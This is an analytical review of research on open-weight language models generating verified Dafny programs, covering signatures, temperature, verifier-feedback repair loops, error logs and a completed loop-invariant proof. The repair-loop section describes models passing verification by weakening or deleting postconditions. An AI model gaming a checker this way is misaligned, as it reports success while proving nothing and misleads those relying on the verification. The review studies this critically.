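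With a signature, temperature made no visible difference to first attempts, but the highest setting did best when models had five attempts. Erfan and colleagues suggest that once the signature has fixed the structure, randomness helps a model find the right invariants. A simpler explanation also fits the results. The five attempts differ more from one another at a high temperature, so at least one is more likely to work, even if no single attempt is any better.

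Erfan and colleagues also say that models given a signature consistently peaked at higher temperatures, typically 0.8. That fits the totals but describes individual models poorly. Only Qwen 3.5-9B, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma had their best five-attempt score at 0.8 alone, and Qwen 3.6-35B peaked at temperature 0.

At a temperature of zero, Qwen 3.6-35B solved two problems on the first attempt and seven in five attempts, which is strange because the attempts should have been nearly identical. Tiny rounding differences on the graphics cards can occasionally change an answer, but they seem unlikely to explain five extra problems out of 11. Perhaps the software didn't apply the temperature setting, or something else changed between the runs.

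Misu and colleagues tuned the temperature on 50 of their 178 problems before the main experiment. GPT-4 did best at 0.75 with the description alone and with the signature, and at 0.5 with worked examples. PaLM-2 did best at 0.5 with either the signature or worked examples. Both studies judged temperatures by verifier acceptance over several attempts, which favors settings that produce varied outputs, so someone who plans to run a model once has little reason to copy them.

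### Why did the signature hurt GPT-4 and help the others?

Part of the contradiction disappears when both studies use the same measure. Erfan and colleagues count a problem as solved if Dafny accepts a program for it. By that standard, adding a signature took GPT-4 from 104 solved problems to 95 with five attempts, and from 58 to 59 on the first attempt. The signature made little difference to GPT-4 or Gemma. PaLM-2 solved some problems with a signature and none without, as did the four lowest-scoring models in 2026. In both studies, a signature helped models that otherwise couldn't get any program past the verifier, and did little for models that could.

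GPT-4's score fell from 19% to 10% because of a separate effect, caused mainly by missing postconditions. The open-weight models may also have omitted postconditions without this showing in their scores. Erfan and colleagues don't report the number of postconditions for each prompt, so this can't be ruled out, though they say they reviewed all verified methods by hand for strong postconditions.

Ambiguity about a method's inputs, as in the sample input for Relational Operators, doesn't by itself explain why the weaker models did poorly, because the verifier accepts a correct proof even if it is about the wrong method. Fixed types could still help by steering the model away from data structures that are hard to reason about.

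A signature also leaves the model with less syntax to get wrong, but this may explain little of the improvement, because the signature is only one line and the model still has to write the loops, quantifiers and invariants. With a signature, GPT-4's parse errors fell from 51 to 44, but its type errors rose from 14 to 30. In Erfan and colleagues' log of outcomes, the share of Qwen 3.5-9B's runs that ended in a syntax error rose from 47% to 65% with the signature, although this model gained the most from having one. The signature might help more as an example of Dafny, by steering a model that has started to drift into Python back to the right language.

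The wording of the task probably matters more. The requests in the 2024 study begin by asking for a method, so GPT-4 knew what to produce even without a signature. Erfan and colleagues ask for a "source file" and then give a contest problem with input, output and samples. A natural response is a whole contest program that reads the numbers and prints the answers. Erfan and colleagues do report programs that used modules Dafny doesn't have, such as `System`, where a programmer used to other languages would look for input and output. A signature makes it clear that the model doesn't need to write code for either. If this is right, a sentence such as "write a method and do not read any input" would bring much of the same benefit.

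Finally, the experiment's own software may have been at fault. If a model wraps its program in Markdown code marks or puts commentary in front of it, and the script passes everything to Dafny, every run fails with a syntax error, however good the program is. The results of GPT-OSS-120B make such a fault plausible. With the description alone, the model solved nothing at any temperature or number of attempts, even after repeated rounds of verifier feedback. With a signature, it solved about half of the problems at the first try, and differences in skill are rarely that clear-cut. However, both prompts ask for raw code in the same words, so a simple formatting fault should have ruined the signature runs as well. A fault that depended on the prompt could still have gone unnoticed, for example if the model reasoned for longer without a signature and exceeded the script's 180-second limit.

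The log gives another reason to doubt the zeros. For Qwen 3.6-35B with a signature, it covers 495 runs, which matches 11 problems at five temperatures with one, three and five attempts. It marks 466 of these runs as verified, leaving 29 that are not, but the results table has 48 failures among the 55 first attempts alone. With the description alone, the log also has 56 verified runs for Qwen 3.5-9B and 46 for Qwen 3 Coder, although the results table has only zeros for both models. For the two GPT-OSS models, the log has no verified runs, which agrees with the table.

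Either one of the tables is wrong, or a problem had to pass some further check before it counted as solved. Erfan and colleagues did run programs on test inputs from uDebug. If those tests affected the scores, a signature would help simply because a test script needs a method's name and parameters to call it.

The published results don't distinguish between these explanations, because adding the signature changed all of these factors at once. Reading the models' replies would quickly show whether the two GPT-OSS models wrote bad Dafny or good Dafny in the wrong format. Testing a signature with meaningless names would separate the effect of the types from that of the names, and a description-only prompt that asked for a method would test the effect of the wording. These checks would be easy to run because anyone can download the models. Until someone does, Erfan and colleagues' conclusion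 that the main bottleneck is mapping requirements to formal signatures remains one of several untested explanations.

The closest thing to a cleaner comparison uses a closed model, GPT-5.5. Liu and colleagues gave it their 178 descriptions, once alone and once with types, parameters, preconditions and postconditions added. Dafny accepted 62.4% of its programs without the additions and 69.7% with them, and the gain was six or seven percentage points on easy, medium and hard problems. The share that also matched the reference program rose from 56.2% to 64.0%. So extra structure needn't weaken specifications when the prompt also supplies the conditions. Although these additions give far more help than a signature alone, GPT-5.5 gained much less from them than the open-weight models appeared to gain from a signature.

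### What open-weight models have not been tried on

The 2026 results from Erfan and colleagues don't include prompts with worked examples, the most successful kind in 2024. They had planned to use such examples, and they recommend retrieval as a remedy for the poor description-only scores. Setting aside the 11 test problems would have left 49 reference programs to use as examples, almost as many as Misu and colleagues had. The omission matters because worked examples got GPT-4 and PaLM-2 to write specifications every time, and weaker models with little Dafny in their training data would seem to have the most to gain from them.

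Other whole-program results for open-weight models are scarce. Breen and colleagues note that most public Dafny benchmarks test proof-writing and few require writing a program, while Liu and colleagues list open models as unexplored. On the VerifyThis competition tasks, Deng and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 had 2 of 154 Dafny programs accepted on the first attempt, and Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen 2.5-72B had none. Closed models of the same period did little better. The best of them, OpenAI's o3-mini, had 7 accepted.

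*VeriContest* (2026) benchmarks more recent models on competitive-programming problems for Verus, a verifier for Rust. On its end-to-end task, where the model writes the specification, code and proof, the open-weight GLM-4.7-Flash solved 0.70% of the problems and Qwen 3.6 solved 0.20%. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 6.76%. When each part was tested separately, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems and an adequate specification for 57.2%, but completed the proof for only 13.8%, even when given the specification and code.

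These scores are far below Qwen 3.6-35B's in Dafny, where it solved 2 of 11 problems without a signature and 7 of 11 with one. The gap arises partly because the language (Rust) and the problems are different, and partly because *VeriContest* defines success more strictly. According to Vempaty and colleagues, the benchmark turns each postcondition into a runnable test that must accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones, so a program with a missing or trivial postcondition gets no credit.

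## Repairing programs from the verifier's error messages

When a program fails, a script can send Dafny's error messages back to the model and ask for a corrected version. Erfan and colleagues call this self-healing. Their headline result is that Gemma 4-31B solved 10 of the 11 problems (90.91%) with it. The loop gives a model both information about its mistakes and more attempts, and more attempts raise the score even if the information is useless.

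### The loop

The procedure is short:

```text
program := model's answer to the description-only or signature prompt
repairs := 0
repeat:
    run Dafny 4.11.0 on program
    if Dafny reports no errors: stop (solved)
    if repairs = 10: stop (failed)
    program := model's answer to the repair prompt
    repairs := repairs + 1
```

A run can therefore produce 11 programs: the first answer and ten repairs. The script waits up to 180 seconds for each answer.

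The repair prompt contains a statement that the model's previous code failed, Dafny's output, and an instruction to "repair the code to satisfy all specifications". Erfan and colleagues say that the script also returns the previous code, although their printed template has no field for it. The template also omits the problem description. Unless the script keeps the whole conversation, the model has to infer the program's purpose from the code.

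A model can use up ten repairs quickly. Dafny doesn't report failed proofs until syntax and type errors are fixed, so a program with a missing bracket, a type mismatch and a missing invariant may need three repairs even if the model fixes every reported error each time.

It is also unclear how many programs each model generated for its score. Erfan and colleagues once call Gemma's 90.91% a verify@5 score. If they ran the whole loop five times, the model had up to 55 attempts at each problem. Running the loop once per problem, temperature and starting prompt would give at most 1,210 programs per model, but their log has 1,893 repair runs for Qwen 3 Coder. It has only 280 for Qwen 3.5-9B, although that model's 88 failures should have led to 880 repairs, so its loop may often have stopped early.

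### Results from both starting points

The table compares repair with five fresh attempts, meaning independent answers to the original prompt. The first number in each cell is the most problems solved at any one temperature, out of 11. The number in brackets is the total over all five temperatures, out of 55.

| Model | Description, five fresh attempts | Description, repair | Signature, five fresh attempts | Signature, repair |
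|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4-31B | 6 (20) | 10 (45) | 7 (26) | 9 (40) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 7 (31) | 9 (38) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 (0) | 1 (2) | 5 (22) | 7 (24) |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 0 (0) | 6 (14) | 5 (20) | 6 (30) |
| Qwen 3.6-35B | 2 (6) | 2 (3) | 7 (21) | 6 (22) |
| Codestral-22B | 3 (9) | 1 (1) | 7 (26) | 6 (19) |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 0 (0) | 3 (5) | 8 (22) | 5 (17) |

Gemma did very well both with and without a signature, and slightly better without one. The difference could be chance, or Gemma may have chosen types and specifications that made its proofs easier. GPT-OSS-120B solved no problems from the description alone at any temperature, but solved up to 9 when given a signature. Erfan and colleagues suggest that error messages are too abstract for a model that has no structure to start from. But most of this model's failures from the description alone were syntax errors,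 which are the most concrete errors Dafny reports. A fault in the experiment's software remains a plausible explanation.

The headline result leaves out the models that did worse with repair than with five fresh attempts. Given a signature, Qwen 3.5-9B solved at most 5 problems with repair, compared with 8 with fresh attempts, and Codestral and Qwen 3.6-35B each solved at most 6, compared with 7. When working from the description, Codestral fell from 3 to 1 with repair.

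A repair run can solve fewer problems than five fresh attempts because only its first attempt is fresh, and each later one builds on a failed program. Given a signature, Qwen 3.5-9B solved 15 of 55 combinations of problem and temperature on the first attempt, 17 with repair and 22 with five fresh attempts.

Codestral's result from the description is harder to explain. At a temperature of zero, it had solved one problem in every experiment without repair. The repair run began with the same prompt, so it should have produced the same accepted program, but Codestral solved no problems. Something other than the repairs must have differed between the experiments.

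When the seven models worked from the description alone, repair doubled their total successes from 35 to 70 of 385, but Gemma accounts for 25 of the 35 additional successes. With a signature, the total was 117 after a single attempt, 168 after five fresh attempts, and 190 with repair. Erfan and colleagues write that repair greatly improves success if the model has a signature to build on. This is true compared with a single attempt, but five fresh attempts achieved most of the same improvement.

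### How a loop stalls, and how it can end too easily

Suppose that a model writes `SumTo`, the method that adds the numbers from 1 to n, but leaves out the final assertion and the upper limit on k. The start of its loop looks like this:

```dafny
  while k < n
    invariant 0 <= k
    invariant s == k * (k + 1) / 2
```

Dafny reports that it could not prove the postcondition `s == n * (n + 1) / 2`. The cause is the missing `k <= n`, but the message doesn't mention it. The model could respond in several ways:

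| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Change the first invariant to `0 <= k <= n` | Dafny accepts the program and has proved the formula |
| Add `invariant s >= 0` | The same error, because the new invariant puts no upper limit on k |
| Add `invariant s >= 0` and change the postcondition to `ensures s >= 0` | Dafny accepts the program but has proved only that the result isn't negative |
| Delete the postcondition | Dafny accepts the program but has proved nothing about the result |

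The second repair shows how a loop can stall. The next prompt contains nearly the same program and the same error, so the model is likely to give nearly the same answer. If it returns the program unchanged and the script keeps no history, the next prompt is identical to the last, and at a temperature of zero the remaining repairs are wasted. Erfan and colleagues saw Qwen 3 Coder repeat an insufficient invariant over several repairs. When given a signature, this model solved six problems at every temperature, possibly because the other five needed an invariant it couldn't find.

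Models also copy their failed programs when they write ordinary code. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on Python exercises. When the prompt included the failed program, 33–68% of the new attempts were nearly identical to it, compared with 2–14% when the model started afresh.

The last two repairs in the table end the loop by weakening the specification. Breen and colleagues supply the specification, and their loop rejects any program that drops one of the original clauses. A whole-program task has no original clauses to check against. Asking the model to "satisfy all specifications" doesn't help, because a program with no specifications also meets that requirement.

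A weak postcondition can also allow incorrect code to pass verification. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a method whose postcondition requires only a non-negative result and whose body returns 0. They found this problem in an early version of their system, which had a repair loop, and added a check that rejects a program unless a postcondition refers to a separately written specification.

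It is unclear how often repair weakens specifications. Liu and colleagues call it a "common failure mode", but their results suggest that most repairs are genuine. Dafny accepted 111 of GPT-5.5's 178 programs before repair and 131 after up to five rounds of plain repair. The number that also matched the reference program rose from 100 to 116, a net gain about four-fifths as large. When Erfan and colleagues ran uDebug's tests, they found several accepted programs with weak specifications, but they don't report how many came from the repair loop.

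### How much would extra attempts achieve alone?

If a fresh attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.2, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵, about 0.67, in five attempts and 1 − 0.8¹⁰, about 0.89, in ten. Going from one attempt to ten would therefore raise the score from 20% to 89% even if the model read no error messages.

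Repair can even look impressive while making each attempt worse. Suppose the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, but each repair succeeds with probability only 0.05 because the model keeps copying its mistake. After ten repairs, the chance of success is

$$1 - 0.8 \times 0.95^{10} \approx 0.52$$

That is well above 20%, but 11 fresh attempts would have reached 91%.

Real problems differ in difficulty, which reduces the value of extra attempts. If half the problems have p = 0.4 and the other half are impossible, the average is still 0.2, but ten attempts per problem solve only about 50% of all problems. The signature results look more like this case. At a temperature of 0.8, the models succeeded on 31% of first attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, five attempts would have solved about 85% of the problems, but they actually solved 52%.

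Even so, fresh attempts came close to repair when the temperature was high enough to make them varied. With a signature and a temperature of 0.8, five fresh attempts solved 40 of 77 model-problem combinations, their best result, while repair solved 38. Repair did best at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.6, solving 42 at each, but it could use more than twice as many programs.

From the description, extra attempts are a less convincing explanation of the gains from repair for Gemma and Qwen 3 Coder. Gemma solved 17 of 44 combinations of problem and temperature within five fresh attempts, excluding temperature zero, where repeated attempts should be identical. Even if all the problems were equally hard, that rate implies that Gemma would solve only about 66% within 11 attempts, but it solved 84% with repair. Qwen 3 Coder never succeeded in a fresh attempt at any temperature, but solved 14 of 55 combinations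 with repair. The estimate for Gemma is rough, and would not hold if the repair loop ran five times per problem. Still, something in the repair prompt probably helped both models.

Something other than the error messages may have caused the improvement. The repair prompt mentions specifications, which the description-only prompt doesn't, and it includes a Dafny program. A first attempt in the wrong format might also improve after any request to try again.

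### What happens with equal budgets

A fair comparison between repair and fresh sampling allows each method the same number of programs. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) made this comparison for ordinary code and found that repair was not always better, especially when few programs were allowed.

*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared single attempts with repair runs in Dafny, using GPT-OSS-120B, which is also one of the seven models in the 2026 study. It supplied formal specifications for 77 textbook algorithms and tested repair runs of various lengths, up to 15 rounds, keeping the total number of programs equal. Repair never did significantly better than single attempts and often did worse. The model had made most of its progress by about the third round. Extra attempts therefore probably account for much of GPT-OSS-120B's rise from 7 to 9 problems,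 although textbook algorithms with supplied specifications are a different task.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that stronger models do learn from the verifier, because the Dafny score of Gemini-3 Flash, a closed Google model, nearly tripled over 15 rounds. But they ran the equal-budget comparison only for GPT-OSS-120B, so while Gemini's improvement may well be due to the feedback, the rise in its score isn't enough to establish that.

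Testing whether the messages themselves help also requires varying what the model sees after a failure. Li and Li (2026) did this in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, using Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematical proofs. They gave two models hard competition problems that came with a failed proof, and allowed four new attempts under each condition. The models were Qwen3.6-27B, a general open-weight model run with its thinking mode off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which is specialized for Lean.

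| What the model saw, besides the problem | Solved by Qwen (of 167) | Solved by DeepSeek-Prover (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| The same, plus a notice that an earlier attempt had failed | 33 | 35 |
| Instruction, notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Instruction, notice, failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Instruction, notice, failed proof and a similar error from another problem | 27 | 12 |
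| Instruction, notice and error message, without the failed proof | 41 | 30 |

When Qwen was shown its failed proof, adding the correct error messages raised the number of problems it solved from 18 to 40. Messages from another problem raised it only to 27, so the content mattered. But the correct messages only made up for the harm done by showing the failed proof, since asking again without showing the proof solved 45. DeepSeek-Prover did not benefit from the messages. When Li and Li showed the models their own failed proofs without an error message, Qwen copied the proof exactly in 17% of its attempts and DeepSeek-Prover in 61%.

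Most of Qwen's benefit came from 50 problems whose failed proofs used the syntax of an older version of Lean. With the error message, it solved 25 of them instead of 8. Dafny could show a similar effect, since version 4 also broke some older code and a message about outdated syntax indicates fairly directly what to change. A message about an unproved postcondition is much less specific.

Repair also uses more tokens per attempt. In a longer experiment with up to 64 attempts on each of 11 problems, Qwen's repair prompts averaged about 9,100 tokens because they included earlier failures, while a fresh prompt took 115. With Qwen, repair solved 44.5% and fresh attempts solved 62.8%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few problems. With DeepSeek-Prover, repair solved 24.5% and fresh attempts solved 75.3%, a difference too large to be due to chance.

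Repair did better in *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), which compared up to five rounds of repair with five independent samples on HumanEval, the Python test set. Repair matched or beat sampling for the three stronger of four models, and used 11–54% fewer tokens with all four. These results may differ from the Lean results because the models were different and because Python error messages may be easier to act on than failed proofs. Repair may also help more in Dafny than in Lean, since a Dafny program is often longer than a competition proof and may contain more working code worth keeping. The Lean results are a good reason to doubt that repair helps in Dafny, but they don't rule it out.

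For whole-program Dafny, the missing experiment would start each problem with the same failed program and compare four conditions:

1. fresh attempts with the original prompt
2. the problem, the failed program and a notice that it failed
3. the same, with Dafny's actual error messages
4. the same, with messages of a similar kind and length from another program.

If the third condition beat the fourth, that would show that the content of the messages matters. If it also beat the first, the repair loop would be worth using. Each condition would need its own best temperature, chosen on other problems, and the comparison should be repeated with equal numbers of tokens. The score would also have to exclude programs with weakened specifications, because repair could otherwise score higher by making the proofs easier. Li and Li avoided this problem because their theorem statements were fixed. Ten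 new programs for each of the 60 problems in NL2VC-60, under each of the four conditions, would come to 16,800 for all seven models, fewer than the 19,000 runs that Erfan and colleagues have already logged.

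## Compilation errors, type errors and failed proofs

The usefulness of a repair loop depends on the type of error. A model can fix a missing semicolon with one small edit, but it may not be able to come up with a missing invariant. Erfan and colleagues logged 19,346 runs and sorted most of them into syntax errors, type errors, failed proofs and verified programs. According to the log, most of the failed programs never reached the prover. However, the log is inconsistent with itself and with the study's other results in several places, so it supports fewer conclusions than its size suggests.

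### Three places to fail

The Dafny user's guide lists the checks in order: syntax, then names and types, then the proof. Each of these three files fails at a different one:

```dafny
// File 1: syntax error
method Zero() returns (r: int)
{ r := 0 }

// File 2: type error
method Zero() returns (r: int)
{ r := "0"; }

// File 3: failed proof
method Zero() returns (r: int) ensures r == 0
{ r := 1; }
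```

The first file lacks the semicolon that must end an assignment. The second is grammatical but has a type error, because `"0"` is a string and `r` is an integer. The third passes the syntax and type checks, but its proof fails because 1 is not 0.

A log that gives each program one category records only its earliest kind of error, because an early error hides later ones. A program logged as a syntax error may therefore contain a correct proof or one that is far from correct.

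Erfan and colleagues call the first two kinds compilation errors, but Dafny's own error catalogue uses that term for failures while translating a program into another language, a step that normally follows verification. The syntax errors in the study included misused keywords and Python-style indentation in place of curly braces. The type errors included sequences treated as sets and calls to predicates that didn't exist.

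### How many programs reached the prover

A program that reached the prover either failed its proof or passed, so the share that got past the first two checks is

$$\frac{\text{failed proofs} + \text{verified}}{\text{all runs}}$$

For Gemma 4-31B, this is (25 + 251)/1,016, or 27%, with the description alone, and (41 + 369)/562, or 73%, with a signature. Each cell in the table below gives the share of runs with the description alone, then with a signature. Some rows don't add up to 100% because some runs have no category in the log.

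| Model | Syntax errors | Type errors | Reached the prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4-31B | 48% → 26% | 21% → 1% | 27% → 73% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 38% → 26% | 44% → 8% | 4% → 37% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77% → 49% | 8% → 6% | 0% → 32% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89% → 49% | 11% → 6% | 0% → 32% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 47% → 65% | 38% → 9% | 9% → 26% |
| Codestral-22B | 57% → 51% | 40% → 27% | 3% → 17% |
| Qwen 3.6-35B | 2% → 0% | 5% → 6% | 93% → 94% |

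If the results are taken at face value, many more programs reached the prover when the model was given a signature, except with Qwen 3.6-35B, which had almost no room to improve. Qwen 3.5-9B made more syntax errors with a signature but far fewer type errors, so the share of its programs that reached the prover tripled. That may be why it gained so much from the signature.

Erfan and colleagues describe the effect differently, writing that syntax errors fell and type errors rose sharply. Type errors did rise when Misu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a signature in 2024. In the 2026 log, however, the share of type errors fell for six of the seven models and rose by one percentage point for the other, Qwen 3.6-35B.

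Erfan and colleagues also conclude that providing a signature makes failed proofs the main obstacle, particularly for the largest models. Failed proofs did become more common, but only 14% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs with a signature ended in one, compared with 49% that ended in syntax errors. Across the whole log, syntax and type errors account for 12,996 of the 14,096 categorized failures, or 92%. The "invariant gap", which they call a critical finding, may be real, but most of the failed programs never reached verification, where it would appear.

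### Does the log add up?

Only four of the log's 21 rows (seven models, each with two starting prompts and repair) add up to their stated totals. The other 17 fall short by 1,168 runs altogether, or 6% of the log, and Qwen 3 Coder accounts for 556 of the missing runs. These could be Dafny timeouts or cases where the model gave no answer within 180 seconds, but Erfan and colleagues don't mention either as a category.

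The signature rows for GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B are identical: 816 runs, 397 syntax errors, 53 type errors, 111 failed proofs and 150 verified programs. Two models are unlikely to match on all five numbers by chance, so someone probably copied one row over the other. The log doesn't show which model the numbers belong to.

Many run counts also differ from the design, which calls for 495 runs per model and prompt. Of the 14 rows without repair, one has exactly 495, two have fewer and 11 have more, up to 1,510. The extra runs may come from the temperature tuning, which used an unspecified subset of the 60 problems, or from repeated experiments.

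Comparing the log with the published success rates gives a stricter test. A problem solved within three attempts implies at least one accepted program and at most three, and a problem solved within five implies at most five. Adding these up over all problems and temperatures gives the smallest and largest number of accepted programs that the 495 signature runs could have produced:

| Model | Runs in the log | Verified in the log | Range implied by the success rates |
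|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 816 | 150 | 90–274 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 816 | 150 | 62–198 |
| Codestral-22B | 792 | 138 | 55–187 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 861 | 224 | 56–182 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 562 | 369 | 62–204 |
| Qwen 3.6-35B | 495 | 466 | 43–157 |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 205 | 29 | 59–181 |

Qwen 3.5-9B has more verified programs than its range allows, but its 366 extra runs could account for that. Gemma has only 67 extra runs, so even if Dafny accepted all of them, its total would be at most 271, not 369. Qwen 3.6-35B has no extra runs, yet its total is almost three times the maximum. The gap is larger when Qwen 3.6-35B is given the description alone. The log then has 438 verified programs out of 470, while the success rates allow at most 36.

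If a further check, such as uDebug's tests, explains the surpluses of accepted programs over solved problems, at least 309 of Qwen 3.6-35B's 466 accepted programs must have failed it. That would be one of the study's most important findings, yet Erfan and colleagues mention only "several instances" of weak specifications. An extra check also can't explain the row for Qwen 3 Coder, which must be incomplete because it lists fewer accepted programs than solved problems.

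The column for failed proofs is also suspicious. Qwen 3.6-35B has no failed proofs in 965 runs without repair, Codestral has none in 2,077, and Qwen 3.5-9B has none in its 861 signature runs. These rows contain 1,299 verified programs. Models that were attempting loop invariants would get some wrong. Either most of these programs gave Dafny almost nothing to prove, or the script put failed proofs in another category. In the second case, more programs reached the prover than the first table shows.

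The repair rows are the least reliable. Each successful repair run ends with one accepted program, so if the loop ran once for each problem, temperature and starting prompt, the log should have as many verified programs as successes. GPT-OSS-120B had 38 successes but has only 20 verified programs in the log. This shortfall could be explained if the log leaves out programs that Dafny accepted before any repair, but that would not explain why the other six models have more verified programs than successes. Qwen 3.6-35B has 651 for 25 successes.

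Even a correct log of repairs would make a model look worse than it is, because a failed loop adds 11 programs and a successful one may add only one or two. GPT-OSS-120B never solved a problem from the description alone, so those 55 loops could have added 605 failures. Erfan and colleagues conclude that Codestral and Qwen 3 Coder slip back into syntax errors during repair. The larger number of programs from failed loops could produce the same pattern, and Qwen 3 Coder's share of syntax errors was lower during repair (31%) than with the description alone (38%).

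### Which conclusions survive

Syntax and type errors outnumber failed proofs in all 21 rows. Even if every run without a category had been a failed proof, the overall ratio would still be more than five to one.

The missing runs probably don't change the direction of the signature's effect either. Even if all of them reached the prover when the model had only the description, and none did when it had a signature, Gemma's share would still rise from 31% to 73% with a signature, Qwen 3 Coder's from 18% to 37%, and Qwen 3.5-9B's from 14% to 26%. The success rates, which come from a different table, also show a large benefit from signatures.

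The size of the effect is much less certain. Gemma's 73% comes from a row that conflicts with Gemma's success rates, one of the two 32% figures is probably a copy, and Qwen 3 Coder's 37% comes from a fragment of its runs. The 94% for Qwen 3.6-35B could be right as a measure of valid Dafny even if failed proofs and verified programs were mixed up in the log, because the measure counts both. It is not evidence that the model solved the problems. The claims about rising type errors and a shift to failed proofs should be dropped unless a recount supports them. Rerunning Dafny on the saved programs, if the team kept them, would resolve most of these doubts without querying the models again.

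### Are syntax errors a passing problem?

Stronger models make very few syntax and type errors. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), models received Dafny code and wrote the specifications and proof annotations for 110 programs. Syntax or type errors caused 27% of GPT-4's attempts to fail, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic. Models would probably make more of these errors if they also had to write the code, because there would be more to get wrong.

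Zhao and colleagues saw a similar change within a single repair loop. Gemini-3 Flash began with syntax and type errors in Dafny, fixed most of them in the first few rounds, and then failed mainly on proofs. In Verus, the verifier for Rust, it was still making syntax and type errors after 15 rounds. They suggest that GPT-OSS-120B also fixed the simple syntax errors and then got stuck on proofs, but in the log of Erfan and colleagues, 96% of that model's repair runs ended in syntax or type errors. The difference may arise because Zhao and colleagues supplied a formal specification, which gives the model some correct Dafny to start from, but a script fault that spoiled the description-only runs would also produce it.

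Natural-language input seems to make these errors more likely with other verifiers as well. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) examined 1,652 errors in 354 functions for VeriFast, which checks C programs. Syntax and type errors made up 23% of the total, and 62% of those came from natural-language input.

All this suggests that a better model, a page of grammar in the prompt or some training on Dafny could remove many syntax errors. But the number of correct programs may not rise as much as the number that reach the prover. *Re:Form* (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Dafny. Of the 115 failures suitable for analysis, 60 had specifications weaker than the reference, and others had invariants that the loop didn't maintain.

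### Why proofs fail

Wesselink and colleagues distinguish four causes of a failed proof: the claim is false, an invariant is too weak, the verifier lacks a fact it needs, or the proof contains too much for the solver to handle. In seven cases where every technique for helping the solver had failed, they tested the claims on examples and found that all seven were false.

Models find it especially hard to supply missing facts. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) fitted a statistical model to 1,540 combinations of program and model configuration to estimate the effects of program length, annotation length and the number of proof helpers (extra steps such as assertions and lemmas). With the other two factors held fixed, each additional line of code reduced the odds of success by about 7%, and each additional proof helper by about 44%.

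### Magic Formula, with the proof completed

The Magic Formula program from Erfan and colleagues counts the whole numbers x from 0 to l for which $ax^2 + bx + c$ is divisible by d. Its only invariant is `0 <= x <= l + 1`, with none for `count`. The printed lines are numbered from 1 to 25 without a gap, so no line was lost in typesetting. Since the team reports that all its reference programs verify, the printed version may be abridged or early.

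The code itself is correct. For $x^2$, d = 2 and l = 2, the values are 0, 1 and 4, so the answer is 2, which the program returns. But the invariant and the failed loop condition together imply only that x = 3, which doesn't rule out a `count` of 7.

The missing invariant must state what `count` means partway through the loop. Let $H_n$ be the set of suitable numbers below n. When the loop has checked every number below x, `count` should equal the size of $H_x$. In the example, $H_0$ is empty, $H_1$ and $H_2$ are both {0}, and $H_3$ is {0, 2}, so `count` goes 0, 1, 1, 2.

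To show that one pass preserves this, Dafny needs a fact about how the set grows:

$$|H_{n+1}| = \begin{cases} |H_n| + 1 & \text{if } d \text{ divides } an^2 + bn + c \\ |H_n| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the first case, $H_{n+1}$ is $H_n$ with n added, and n is new because everything in $H_n$ is smaller. This is obvious to a person, but Dafny often doesn't try to prove two sets equal unless the program asserts it. In an even simpler example from the Dafny tutorial, Dafny can't prove that multiplying each element of {0, 1, 2} by 1 gives the same set without an added assertion.

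The completed version puts the fact into a lemma and uses `x * x` where the original calls a separate power function. Here, `|S|` means the size of the set S.

```dafny
predicate Hit(a: int, b: int, c: int, d: int, x: int)
  requires d > 0
{ (a * x * x + b * x + c) % d == 0 }

ghost function Hits(a: int, b: int, c: int, d: int, n: int): set<int>
  requires d > 0
{ set x: int | 0 <= x < n && Hit(a, b, c, d, x) }

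lemma OneMore(a: int, b: int, c: int, d: int, n: int)
  requires d > 0 && n >= 0
  ensures |Hits(a, b, c, d, n + 1)| ==
    |Hits(a, b, c, d, n)| + (if Hit(a, b, c, d, n) then 1 else 0)
{
  if Hit(a, b, c, d, n) {
    assert Hits(a, b, c, d, n + 1) == Hits(a, b, c, d, n) + {n};
  } else {
    assert Hits(a, b, c, d, n + 1) == Hits(a, b, c, d, n);
  }
}

method MagicFormula(a: int, b: int, c: int, d: int, l: int)
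  returns (count: int)
  requires d > 0 && l >= 0
  ensures count == |Hits(a, b, c, d, l + 1)|
{
  assert Hits(a, b, c, d, 0) == {};
  var x := 0;
  count := 0;
  while x <= l
    invariant 0 <= x <= l + 1
    invariant count == |Hits(a, b, c, d, x)|
  {
    OneMore(a, b, c, d, x);
    if Hit(a, b, c, d, x) { count := count + 1; }
    x := x + 1;
  }
}
```

The loop ends with x = l + 1, which turns the second invariant into the postcondition. The proof doesn't depend on the quadratic, so it would work for any other test in `Hit`. Wesselink and colleagues recommend small lemmas for this sort of fact about set sizes, since the solver can prove them with little computation on their own but may have difficulty with them inside a large method.

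The original's second postcondition requires the result to be l + 1 when a and b are 0 and d divides c, because every number then qualifies. The loop has no invariant for that case either. Adding `invariant a == 0 && b == 0 && c % d == 0 ==> count == x` would supply one, although Z3 might need a further hint to simplify the products.

People encounter the same gap. In *proving the 100 prisoners and a lightbulb with dafny*, Ferreira asked for help with a puzzle in which one prisoner counts the others. The answer used an invariant connecting the counter to the size of a set and a helper lemma.

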